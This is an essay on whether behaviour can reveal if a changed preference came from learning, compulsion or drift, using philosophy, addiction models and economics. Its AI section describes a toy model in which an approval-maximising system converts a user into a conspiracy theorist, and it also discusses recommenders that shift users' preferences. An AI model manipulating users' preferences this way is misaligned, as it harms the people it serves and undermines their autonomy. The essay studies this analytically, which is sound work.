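# Can behaviour show whether a changed preference is informed, compulsive or the product of drift?

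## The question and the terms it needs

A person's preferences change when they come to rank their options differently. This can happen for many reasons, such as learning something, becoming addicted to something, or slowly taking on the tastes of those around them. But an observer mostly sees choices, and different causes can lead to the same choices.

The philosopher Jon Elster ran into this difficulty in the early 1980s. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, an essay on two of Elster's books, illustrates it with a farmer who once worked in the city and now returns, full of nostalgia, to the countryside. The question is whether the farmer is "an addict or an informed individual". The farmer may know which life is better from having tried both, or the early years on the land may have left a pull that has little to do with judgement. The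 move looks the same in either case, since habit and learning, as Mongin reports the point, outwardly resemble one another.

Elster's 1982 chapter *Sour grapes* describes a labourer who moves from farm to city, a case taken from a remark by the economist Amartya Sen. The labourer prefers the countryside before the move and the city some time afterwards. Elster reasons that if the labourer learned something, a return to the farm should not by itself undo the change, whereas a preference that had merely adapted to its surroundings would shift back. He admits that the test can fail, because some addictions are also irreversible and further learning can reverse the effects of earlier learning.

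The answer matters for policy. Suppose a government is considering moving farm workers into better-paid city jobs that they say they do not want. If they would learn something from living in the city, there is a case for giving their later view more weight than their present one. But if they would come to like whichever place they lived in, the government cannot learn much from their preferences about which place is better for them.

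### What the words mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person rates X above Y. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that in economics the evaluation should also be total, covering everything the person thinks relevant. The main rival is Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference by choice alone, without reference to the mind. Compulsion is close to impossible on that definition, because anyone who keeps choosing to drink counts as preferring to drink. Hausman rejects the approach outright, and that seems right for the farmer's case. Choices are imperfect evidence of preferences because they also depend on beliefs and circumstances. For example, a farmer who leaves the city because the rent has doubled may rank the two lives as before.

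Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This suits the study of recommendation software, which works on automatic reactions as much as on considered ones. But it also counts some automatic cravings as preferences, which makes it harder to distinguish what drives a person from what the person would rank higher. The narrower definition keeps the two distinct, but under it, an observer who sees someone's choices change does not yet know whether the person's evaluation changed too.

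A preference's *formation history* is the causal process by which the person came to have it.

*Informed preference change* happens when relevant true information or experience alters what a person wants, and the person takes it in and can weigh it. A smoker who sits through a lecture on lung disease and absorbs none of it doesn't meet this standard. Some philosophers describe a stricter standard, "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the pertinent facts and no errors of reasoning. Hardly any real change of mind would meet it. To count as informed in the weaker sense used here, the farmer needs only to have lived in both places and drawn a conclusion.

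*Compulsion* is continuing to want or choose something despite no longer valuing the result, or despite valuing stopping more. Researchers disagree about how to define the word. Aristotle limited it to cases in which the person contributes nothing, as when a strong wind carries someone off. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* accepts that addiction does not fit this definition, because people with addictions sometimes resist and often choose when to give in, and defends a weaker notion, "motivational compulsion". Another common definition, which *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* adopts, combines reduced voluntary control with persistence despite negative consequences. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, object that defining compulsion as persistence despite harm relies mainly on animal experiments and does not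 fully capture what clinicians see in people. Persistence despite harm is also too broad a criterion. A mountaineer who loses two toes to frostbite and climbs again the next season meets it, but may have fully considered the risks.

*Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) distinguishes compulsion by a separation between wanting (the drive to seek something) and liking (the pleasure it gives). Addicts may regard their drug as nasty and worthless and still want it intensely. Their desire persists despite knowledge that would end an ordinary desire. Yet it is very hard to resist rather than irresistible. Airline pilots and anaesthetists who must pass random drug tests to keep their jobs are remarkably good at giving up. An observer therefore cannot identify compulsion simply by looking for people who never manage to stop.

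*Drift* is gradual change that comes from exposure, habit, noise or outside influence, without reasons the person has weighed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects many examples from psychology, including the finding that people often come to value an option more because they chose it, especially when they had no firm view beforehand. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that whole societies also drift, through slow cultural change and as generations replace one another.

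Drift is the least tidy of these terms because it is defined by an absence, so it covers several kinds of change. Noise may flip a choice today and flip it back tomorrow. A habit may take weeks to fade, and a taste absorbed from a whole culture may never fade while the person lives in it. A single pattern of behaviour is unlikely to mark them all. A preference can also have a mixed history. A teenager starts smoking because friends do, gets hooked, and at forty reads the medical evidence and decides to keep an occasional cigar. Asking which history explains the cigar may only be asking which one contributed most.

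### Whether a preference should count

These terms all describe causes, but *legitimacy* is normative. A new preference is legitimate if it deserves the deference that people normally give to one another's preferences. A complete film of the farmer's life, with a reliable commentary on the farmer's thoughts, would show how the nostalgia formed but not whether a planner ought to honour it.

How a preference changed is connected to whether the change is legitimate. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and they draw on an account of autonomy under which learning and deliberate self-shaping are acceptable while manipulation and induced addiction are not. That is a reasonable starting rule, but the cause of a change does not by itself settle whether the change is legitimate. Parents and schools instil fairness and self-control in children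 largely by habituation, a practice defended since Aristotle, and few people think the results are illegitimate because the child never weighed the reasons. A salesman, by contrast, can tell a customer only relevant truths but select them to steer the customer towards the more expensive car. The customer's new preference rests on true information, but one might still reasonably object to it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a related point with a toy model. An AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now wants the system never to do this, but once converted he would want it always to do so. Most readers will side with the present Bob. But when Carroll and colleagues change the story and keep the mathematics the same, the influence looks desirable in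 some versions. They conclude that the formal structure of such a case, meaning who would want what and when, may not identify the right standard for judging it. Judging it also requires a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Five patterns that might reveal a history

Nobody has a complete record of how a preference changed, so the factual question has to start from what people do and say. Five patterns might help answer it, and each has some merit.

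1. *Persistence after abstinence*: if a person goes without something for weeks and wants it as much as before, recent use is probably not what keeps the want alive.
2. *Sensitivity to framing*: a frame is a feature of how a choice appears that should not matter to its merits, such as which option is the default, so a preference that flips with the frame probably does not rest on the merits.
3. *Stability under new information*: someone who has already weighed the relevant facts should have little reason to move when a few more arrive, whereas a preference that rested on ignorance should give way.
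4. *Regret reports*: people know things about their own wants that no one else can see, and a person who says "I wish I had never started" seems to disown the want.
5. *Reversal rates*: a reversal is choosing differently when the same choice, or an earlier plan, comes up again, and someone who has settled a matter for good reasons should seldom do it.

None of these is as clear as it sounds. A well-informed person's preference may stay stable under new information because the news adds nothing, but the addict Holton and Berridge describe also holds steady, because the craving does not respond to news. Information that ought to change the person's mind would be a better test. Some reversals also occur without indicating a problem. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants who said which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney changed their answer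 to the same case about 6–20% of the time on average. Timing alone can also cause a reversal. Kanwal and Tran describe the familiar pattern in which people plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it is within reach, although they have learned nothing new.

### How much a pattern is worth

A pattern is a *behavioural signature* of a history if it is more probable under that history than under another. The *likelihood ratio* measures by how much:

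likelihood ratio = P(pattern, given history A) ÷ P(pattern, given history B)

A ratio of 1 means that the pattern does not help the observer choose between A and B, however well it fits A. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence for A. The observer multiplies the odds they gave A against B before seeing the pattern by the ratio to get the odds they should give afterwards.

In this example, the figures are invented. Someone develops a strong liking for an activity, then goes without it for eight weeks. The desire has a 0.8 probability of surviving the eight weeks if it came from an informed change, 0.3 if it came from habit (one of the forms of drift) and 0.7 if it came from addiction (the standard case of compulsion). If the desire survives, the likelihood ratio in favour of an informed change is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, relative to habit and 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.1, relative to addiction.

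If the observer began by thinking the three histories equally likely, and ruled out any others, their beliefs would move like this:

| History | Chance that the desire survives (invented) | Belief beforehand | Belief if it survives | Belief if it fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed change | 0.8 | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| Habit | 0.3 | 33% | 17% | 58% |
| Addiction | 0.7 | 33% | 39% | 25% |

If a preference persists after abstinence, that is considerable evidence against habit as the explanation, but hardly any against addiction. So whether persistence shows that the preference is informed depends on which alternative explanation it is being compared with.

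Repeating the test is a slow way to tell an informed change from addiction. If each eight-week period of abstinence counted as independent evidence, the desire's survival through three periods would favour an informed change over habit by more than ten to one. Reaching ten to one over addiction would take eighteen periods, or nearly three years of abstinence. The periods would not be independent, however, because whatever kept the desire alive through one is probably still present in the next.

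A better plan is to add a pattern that separates informed change from addiction, which abstinence does little to separate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of people with an informed preference report regret and 60% of addicts do. A person who reports no regret then gives a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, in favour of an informed change over addiction, which is stronger evidence than six successful abstinences. Only data could show whether real regret reports are nearly that useful.

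The figure of 0.7 for addiction may look high to anyone who thinks of addiction as a need to avoid withdrawal, but alcohol and heroin addicts often relapse long after withdrawal is over. People who have come through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug than people who never started, typically when they meet a cue they associate with their old use. Holton and Berridge argue that if addiction were only a need to avoid withdrawal, these people should be the least likely to take the drug, since they have already gone through quitting and know better than anyone what addiction is like.

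### Why the question arises for AI

Recommender systems and chat assistants that adapt to their users learn much from choices, so their designers have to decide which changes in those choices the system should follow. Carroll and colleagues give the case of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. She may have learned that her health scare was a false alarm, or she may just be craving a burger, and her request could read the same in either case. An assistant that always held Alice to her old wishes would refuse her even if she had good reason to change her mind. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI alignment, argues that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values without forestalling legitimate ones.

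The system may also be a cause of the change it is used to interpret. In the model with Bob, the first dose of conspiracy material loses the system 100 points because Bob still dislikes it, but every later dose gains 100 because by then he likes it. A system that maximises Bob's approval as he gives it, over more than two steps, will therefore always convert him, and his approval afterwards will be genuine. Outside toy models the influence is harder to trace. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, observe that when someone keeps selecting the same kind of material, the cause may be a preference they already had, their earlier exposure, or both. Similarly, a user's next prompt to an assistant may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies.

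## What philosophical accounts of preference formation say behaviour should show

Philosophers have proposed several criteria for separating sound changes of preference from defective ones. Most of them wanted to know which preferences deserve respect and gave little thought to how an outsider might check, so an observer usually has to infer what behaviour each criterion implies. For almost every criterion, someone could also behave that way for a different reason.

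### When an option goes out of reach

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees some ripe grapes, cannot reach them, and says that they are too green. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he will not get them. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which a person recognises that some options are closed and deliberately shapes their wants to fit, as the Stoics recommended. Both processes leave people content with less. Elster thinks that planning is compatible with autonomy, roughly a person's control over their own ends, and that adaptation is not, because it happens without the person's awareness.

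Elster also says how adaptation and planning should look to an observer. Adaptation usually downgrades the options that are out of reach, while planning upgrades the ones within reach. He adds that adaptation tends to *overshoot*, changing preferences more than the situation requires. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, reads these remarks as descriptions rather than definitions.

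Suppose a woman wants a flat in the city centre, finds out she will never get one, and settles in a suburb. The invented figures below give the highest monthly rent she would pay for a home in each place.

| | City centre | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 700 |
| After planning | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| After sour grapes | 650 | 700 |
| After sour grapes that overshoot | 200 | 700 |

She prefers the suburb in all of the last three rows, so her choice between the two flats would not reveal which process she went through. The rents she would offer would reveal it, but only because money provides a scale that is independent of both flats. Mongin's underlying objection is that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero. Without one, lowering the value of the flat in the centre and raising the value of the one in the suburb can amount to the same change. Money helps only if she values it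 as much as before. If she has stopped caring about money, she will offer more for everything.

Overshooting should be easier to spot. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, suggests that it comes from habitually scorning the unattainable thing and rehearsing its defects, which hides a remaining desire. If so, the woman should sneer at central flats, even at a very low rent, while the question is hypothetical, but quickly take one when it is actually offered. Breakey expects the same quick reversal once the lover, the promotion or the grapes become available.

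But people also reverse their preferences quickly for good reasons. Breakey distinguishes sour grapes from "Hellenistic adaptation", in which someone drops a desire because it has little chance of success and is making them unhappy. For example, a runner with a ruined knee might lose interest in racing and come to love swimming, then return to racing within a month of a surgeon repairing the knee. The return is sensible because the reason for giving up the desire has gone, but the runner's behaviour looks just like the fox's reversal.

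The advice people give others may be more useful here. On Breakey's account, the fox concludes that nobody would want those grapes, while the runner concludes only that racing is a bad goal for someone with that knee. So the runner should still encourage a healthy friend to enter a race. Breakey gives the example of a woman in an illiberal society who decides that a working life is not for her. That may be reasonable, but it becomes sour grapes if she also believes that a working life would be wrong for her daughters, even if circumstances changed. However, people who have learned something also give general advice. A retired miner who tells his children to stay out of the mines is probably well informed. Advice can therefore help distinguish sour grapes from sensible resignation, but not from an informed change.

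Barry, who reviewed Elster's book for the London Review of Books in 1983, doubted that spontaneous adaptation is irrational. Most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose the taste for what they can't, and Barry saw nothing wrong with the English having a stronger taste for knick-knacks and a weaker one for poaching in 1850 than in 1750. He suspected that the real fault of the fox in the sour grapes fable is self-delusion. If so, an observer should look for false beliefs rather than changed wants, for example by asking the fox to predict whether the next animal to eat the grapes will spit them out.

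Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, proposes coherence as a different sign, because planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes do not. The woman who scorns the city centre but picks the most central hotel on every trip would show that her preference is sour grapes. Colburn sets this proposal aside, partly because it overlooks some variants of sour grapes. A fox who persuades himself that all red grapes are sour has consistent tastes, even though he is more deluded than the original fox.

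Elster also suggested a formal condition, though tentatively. If the set of available options changes, an autonomous person's strict preferences should not reverse. In symbols, let P₁ stand for strict preference when one set of options is available and P₂ for strict preference when another is. Then there should be no pair of options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

The condition allows a preference to fade into indifference but not to reverse. Taken literally, it is too strict even for Elster's purposes. The planner in the table breaks it, as the sour-grapes cases do, because she used to prefer the centre and now prefers the suburb. She could have stopped preferring the centre without breaking the condition only if she had raised the suburb to exactly 1,000.

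Mongin shows that the condition also conflicts with another of Elster's criteria. Elster takes unsatisfied wants as evidence of autonomy, since a person whose favourite option is unavailable has presumably not adapted their wants to what is available. Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution, where x is life before it, y is the industrial society that followed, and z is a fairer industrial society. Afterwards people want z and cannot have it, so their preferences look autonomous by the criterion of unsatisfied wants. But their strict preference between x and y has reversed, so their preferences do not look autonomous by the formal condition. Applying either criterion also requires knowing how people rank options that they cannot have and may never have imagined, such as industrial society for a villager in 1750.

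Mongin grants that overshooting might be observable but complains that "the test is missing". One obstacle is that adaptation and planning often occur together. He discusses a soldier who asks for a transfer to the front, perhaps hoping that battle will make him braver, and who then becomes excessively indifferent to danger. The soldier overshot, as adaptation predicts, but as part of a plan. Mongin concludes that such a case is no evidence either way.

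Economists use "adaptive" more broadly, for preferences that shift in favour of whatever a person currently has. *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* proves that, under some technical conditions, a person with such preferences can never return to the starting point through a series of moves that each seemed an improvement at the time. A man who longs for Paris whenever he is in London, and for London whenever he is in Paris, does go in circles, so his preferences are not adaptive in this sense. The theorem therefore helps an observer rule out adaptation, but it doesn't help distinguish adaptation from learning, because someone who moves once and stays may have adapted or may have learned which city is better.

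### When the person learns the cause, or the facts

Colburn thinks that Elster was nearly right about what is wrong with sour grapes. The process is unconscious, but so are many harmless ones, such as those that usually make people hungry or sleepy. Colburn argues that autonomy is undermined by *covert influence*, a cause that can explain a preference only if the person is unaware of it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience leave wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it for its taste.

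This suggests an experiment in which people are told what caused their preference and then asked whether they still want the thing. Sometimes they should stop wanting it. Crisp imagines a brand of cosmetics whose advertising plays on an unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly said "do you have a sense of adventure? Then use these cosmetics" would be ridiculous, and nobody would buy the product.

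But Crisp also points out that a planted desire can survive disclosure. Colburn replies that the explanation of the desire then changes. Either the filmgoers find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they disown the desire and are left with an unwanted craving. Colburn's reply seems right, but it means the experiment shows only how people regard a desire once they know where it came from. Two people who both still want the ice cream may have acquired the desire in quite different ways. The experiment also does little to detect addiction, because a heavy smoker usually knows that nicotine causes the craving and craves a cigarette anyway.

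The opposite mistake is also possible. A man who learns that he supports a charity only because its leaflet arrived first may drop it out of embarrassment, even though he had good reasons to give. An experimenter could check for this by telling some participants a false story about the cause. If they abandon the preference as often as those who hear the truth, they are reacting to being told, and the result is no evidence about the real cause.

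Donald Bruckner's test, which Breakey quotes, depends less on where a preference came from. It counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game. If Bruckner is right about what matters, Amy can think through this history and keep playing, and she would count it a real loss if someone stopped her. Her preference deserves respect although its origin was exploitative.

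Breakey expects misguided preferences to fail this test. He cites Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher, on girls who notice that men value them only for giving pleasure and so place all their hopes in adorning themselves. They do not see what else might make them happy, or how short-lived this kind of happiness is. But the result depends heavily on what they know when they reflect. A girl of fourteen who has never met a woman with a profession could examine her preference for a week and still endorse it. Her endorsement would then show that the preference fits her other beliefs, some of which are false.

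In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, published in the late 1970s, Richard Brandt addressed this gap by supplying the facts. He held that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, without rewards or pressure from anyone else. A smoker, for example, would have to picture the damaged lung each time they reached for the packet, rather than read a leaflet once.

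On Brandt's account, a desire that rests on ignorance or an accident of upbringing should weaken with repeated exposure to relevant information, while an informed desire should hold steady. Cravings are a problem for this account. A craving of the kind Holton and Berridge describe, for a drug that the addict regards as worthless, might survive repeated exposure and would then count as rational by Brandt's criterion.

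A fading desire is also ambiguous, because the exposure may itself condition the person. Suppose someone who enjoys kissing agrees that before every kiss they will picture, accurately and in detail, the bacteria that pass between mouths. After a hundred repetitions the desire may well be gone, because they have learned to associate kissing with disgust, much as a bad oyster can put someone off oysters. It seems wrong to say they have discovered that kissing was never worth wanting.

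Timing does not reliably separate the effect of learning a fact from the effect of conditioning. Conditioning normally takes repetition, and although a fact can change someone's mind at once, people often hear a fact without taking it in, which is why Brandt asks for repetition. If a desire fades at the tenth exposure, the person may have finally taken in the fact, or the disgust may have built up. A more informative test would show a second group images that are just as unpleasant but irrelevant to the choice. If the desire fades equally in that group, conditioning is the likelier explanation.

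Franklin and colleagues object that the usual requirement to reflect calmly and with plenty of time is itself a *meta-preference*, a preference about which of one's preferences should win. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in emotional moments, and there is some evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. If someone wants one thing when calm and another during an argument, an observer therefore cannot assume that the calm preference is the correct one.

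### When the person tries to stop

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who may take the same drug in the same quantities. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and struggles against it without success. The willing addict is glad to have it and would try to bring the craving back if it began to fade. Frankfurt argues that they differ in their second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have.

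A record of consumption would not distinguish a willing addict from an unwilling one, but other behaviour should. The unwilling addict throws away supplies, asks friends not to lend money and signs up for treatment. The clearest test would be to offer both a free, painless pill that permanently removes the craving. The unwilling addict should take it and the willing addict should refuse. Attempts to quit are a less clear test because they depend on how hard quitting is as well as on how much the person wants to quit.

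For the same reason, the fact that an addict isn't trying to quit doesn't show that the addict is willing. Breakey describes *learned helplessness*, in which people find that nothing they do improves their situation and so stop acting on their preferences. An addict who has failed to quit ten times may have given up trying but still hate the drug as much as ever. This addict would look willing to someone who began watching only after the tenth failure.

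A person's struggle against a desire does not always show that the desire is not her own. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of that reluctance. By the second-order criterion the reluctance is not her own, and an observer might compare her to the unwilling addict. Friedman thinks the reluctance may be more her own than the wish to obey, which she finds suspect, and most people would probably agree. Trying to stop is good evidence that a person disapproves of a desire, but the disapproval may itself be a product of upbringing.

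Frankfurt's distinction also doesn't exactly match the one between compulsive and non-compulsive behaviour. The willing addict still values taking the drug, so he is not acting compulsively, at least for now. If he came to hate the drug next year, he might be unable to stop. His present drug use would not show this, because he has never had a reason to try stopping.

### What the person would have agreed to beforehand

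Most of the evidence considered so far comes from people whose preferences have already changed, and the change may affect their answers. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking people earlier about their *preference-change preferences*, meaning their preferences over how their preferences form. Someone may be happy for a film club to broaden their taste but object to a website doing so to sell advertising. If a recommender system could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask permission before showing the item. Ashton and Franklin compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents so they can avoid some reactions.

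They propose this because they think finding the cause of a change is not enough. Some earlier technical solutions try to remove a recommender's incentive to shift its users' preferences, or to penalise shifts that would not have happened under randomly chosen recommendations. But a user may welcome a shift that the recommender caused. One of the two authors would like to enjoy mushrooms, because disliking them rules out so many dishes, and would presumably be grateful to any system that brought about the change.

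Advance consent is useful to an observer because the new preference cannot have influenced it. It also relies on meta-preferences, which Ashton and Franklin argue change less readily than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness may change both.

Consent to a preference change still does not always match how the preference was formed. A man who refuses to listen to any argument against his religion may overhear one on a train, think about it for months and lose his faith. That change was informed, though he would have declined it in advance. Someone else may agree to an evening at the slot machines, knowing that people get hooked, and get hooked. Ashton and Franklin also point out that a recommender could manipulate users and still obtain their genuine consent, by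 shifting their meta-preferences first. It is unknown how easy this would be. To rule it out, an observer would need a record of the user's meta-preferences from before they used the system, and few such records are likely to exist.

In essays on the value change problem, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are illegitimate, and that legitimacy depends mainly on what happens during the change. Ammann compares people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so any objection to Elsa's case must concern how the taste was acquired. Ammann proposes that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed or stopped it at any point, while Elsa largely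 could not. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps serving videos of it, falls somewhere in between.

Some readers have replied that social influence is everywhere. People who join a new group often start by pretending to hold its values, and because the pretence is hard to keep up, they come to hold them sincerely. Hardly anyone objects to this. This shows that outside influence cannot be what makes a change illegitimate, or nearly every change would be. The reply is weaker against the idea that the person should be able to stop. Students who pick up the politics of new friends can usually drop the friends, though they would lose something by it, whereas Elsa may not be able to leave the cult.

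The ability to stop isn't a perfect criterion either, because people can't stop some changes halfway, even changes they would endorse throughout. Becoming a parent usually changes what a person cares about, and nobody can try it for six months and then go back. The ability to stop is also hard to observe. Members who could leave a group but are happy there attend the same meetings as members who can't leave. An observer would have to see what happens when someone tries to leave to tell them apart.

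## What models of learning, habit and addiction predict

Economists and psychologists have built formal models of how wants grow and fade. These models predict how a person will behave after a period of abstinence, a piece of news or a reminder. They leave out much of what interests philosophers, but they help to show which observations could distinguish between the ways a preference might have formed. Two very different models often predict the same behaviour.

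### Learning by trying things

The simplest model of learning treats liking as a forecast of how much one will enjoy something. After each experience, the person moves the forecast part of the way towards what happened:

new forecast = old forecast + (latest enjoyment − old forecast) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of experiences behind the old forecast. Suppose someone expects to enjoy oysters at 2 out of 10, counts that guess as one tasting (n = 1), and then enjoys every plate at 8. The forecast rises to 5 after the first plate, 6 after the second and 6.5 after the third. The tenth plate raises it by only about 0.05. The equation does not include time, so a year without oysters does not change the forecast.

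A person who has learned to like oysters should therefore want them as much after eight weeks of abstinence as before. They should change their mind often at first and rarely later. Once they have eaten many oysters, another good one should hardly affect their preference, but news that the local beds are polluted still could, because eating oysters taught them nothing about pollution. If they regret anything, it should be a bad plate or not having started sooner. The equation doesn't include how the options are presented, but this presumably matters most at the beginning, when a diner can only guess what they will like and may order whatever the menu lists first.

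People can also fail to learn what they like. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, model a shopper who learns a taste completely from one mouthful, never forgets it and plans ahead perfectly. Even this shopper may leave some foods untried for life, because trying one means giving up something else. When an unfamiliar food looks worse than the alternatives, the shopper tries it only if

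enjoyment given up today < δ × expected future gain from knowing,

where δ is the weight the shopper puts on the future. For example, suppose the shopper enjoys mangoes at 6, and an unfamiliar fruit has a one-in-five chance of being a 9 and otherwise will be a 3. The fruit is worth 4.2 on average, so trying it costs 1.8 today. Knowing about it is worth 0.6 each time it turns up again, since there is a one-in-five chance of gaining 3. Even with no discounting, trying it pays only if the shopper expects to meet it more than three more times. If the fruit is rare, the shopper will sensibly never try it, and may miss something they would have loved.

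Stability is therefore better evidence for some preferences than for others. Someone who keeps eating a food has at least tasted it, while someone who keeps refusing it may never have. One of the paper's authors had not eaten celeriac until recently because she expected to dislike it, and then found that she liked it. An observer who saw her refuse it every week would have seen a stable preference that was based on a guess. Offering a free taste would test such a preference better than watching for more weeks.

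Delaney and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 646 people bought invented fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. The software gave each participant a rough guess of what each fruit was worth to them and replaced it with the true value once they bought that fruit. Only 16% of participants with 10 rounds tried every fruit, compared with 50% of those with 20. The guesses were right on average at the start, but participants' beliefs ended up too low. This happened because people bought the fruits they had overvalued and learned their true value, but often didn't buy the ones they had undervalued, so those guesses went uncorrected.

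In the last of 20 rounds, 97% of participants bought nothing new, so almost nobody was still learning. Yet about three in ten chose a basket that was not the best one given the information they had. Reversals became rarer after the first few rounds, as a learning model predicts, but some of the later ones were probably mistakes.

### The habit stock

A habit depends on how much a person has consumed and how recently. Economists often represent it as a stock that rises with consumption and fades without it:

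next week's stock = (1 − d) × this week's stock + this week's consumption

In symbols, Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Sₜ + cₜ, where d is the share of the stock that fades each week. *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old* (Piccoli and Tiezzi, 2023) uses an equation of this form for smoking and calls S an "addiction stock".

If d is 0.1 and someone eats ten pastries a week, the stock settles at 100, where ten units fade each week and the pastries add ten. After eight weeks without pastries, 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the stock remains.

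To predict behaviour, the model also needs a rule that connects the stock to consumption. A simple rule is cₜ = 5 + 0.05Sₜ, which gives ten pastries a week when the stock is 100. In the first week after the eight-week break, this person will eat about seven pastries. But those pastries rebuild the stock, and consumption climbs back towards ten, with the gap halving about every three months. An observer who checks in the first week will conclude that the break weakened the want, but a year later the effect will have almost disappeared. The change will last only if something else changes too, such as the bakery on the way to work closing.

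The result also depends heavily on d, which nobody knows in advance. If only 1% of the stock faded each week, 92% would remain after eight weeks, and the habit would look just like a learned taste. A better experiment would compare breaks of different lengths. If the want comes from a habit, longer breaks should weaken it more, but if it comes from learning, the length should make no difference. The way the want first grew is less useful evidence, because both models predict quick growth that levels off.

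The simplest habit model describes a short-sighted person who responds to the stock of past consumption and to today's price, but not to the future. News that pastries cause heart disease at sixty should have no effect on them. Framing should have no effect either, except that a default that gets someone to eat more pastries will build up the stock.

### Rational addiction and future prices

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave the person with a habit stock complete foresight. This person chooses how much to consume now so as to maximise

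U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …,

where each u is the satisfaction of one period and depends on consumption in that period and on the stock. A harmful stock lowers satisfaction overall, which is a form of tolerance, but it also makes the next dose worth more compared with going without. On their definition, a person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. This happens when the stock increases the appeal of the next dose by more than it increases the expected future cost. They apply the idea to jogging and religion as well as to heroin.

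When the effect is strong enough, the stock has a critical level. Consumption grows to a steady high level if the stock is above it and falls to zero if the stock is below it. Suppose the critical level for the pastry eater is 40. An eight-week break leaves the stock at 43, so the habit returns in full, while a nine-week break leaves it at 39, so the person gives up pastries for good. Two people with the same history and almost the same break could therefore end up at opposite extremes, so a single case of successful quitting is weak evidence of how the want arose.

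The critical level also means that a temporary event can leave someone permanently addicted. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who took up drugs under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. Most gave them up after returning to the United States, but many did not. A temporary event can also have a lasting effect through learning, as when someone tries a free sample of celeriac and finds they like it. The two differ in that a long enough break should end the addiction but not the liking for celeriac.

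Becker and Murphy also predict that strong addictions end abruptly, or "cold turkey". But someone who learns that pastries are making them ill may stop overnight too, so an abrupt end is weak evidence of addiction.

The main test of the theory uses expected future prices. Suppose a government announces in January that a cigarette tax will rise in June. A short-sighted smoker has no reason to smoke less before June. A rational addict expects to smoke less after June, so the stock that January's cigarettes build up is worth less to them, and they should start cutting down at once.

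Early studies generally found that people smoked less in the year before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, doubted that smokers could have known so far ahead, since American states enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year before they took effect. They found that smoking fell in the months between a tax rise becoming law and taking effect.

A more serious problem for the early studies is that their standard test also makes milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive, as *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) showed. This happens partly because consumption of such goods changes slowly from year to year. The standard equation also explains this year's consumption partly by next year's consumption, a relationship that is hard to estimate reliably. *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2021)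 reanalysed the same Canadian data using next year's price instead, and only cigarettes still looked rationally addictive.

There is fairly good evidence that smokers look ahead, but looking ahead is compatible with compulsion. Gruber and Köszegi built a model of smokers who look ahead but fail to carry out their plans. Its predictions about prices are so similar to those of Becker and Murphy's model that their data could not distinguish the two. The choice of model still matters for policy, because Gruber and Köszegi estimate that the best cigarette tax is at least a dollar a pack higher if smokers fail to carry out their plans.

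Rational addicts should also respond to information about future harm. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. They argue that this refutes the view that most smokers were short-sighted, though they accept that those who kept smoking may have been. But the average could have fallen partly because fewer people started smoking, which would be weak evidence about people who were already addicted.

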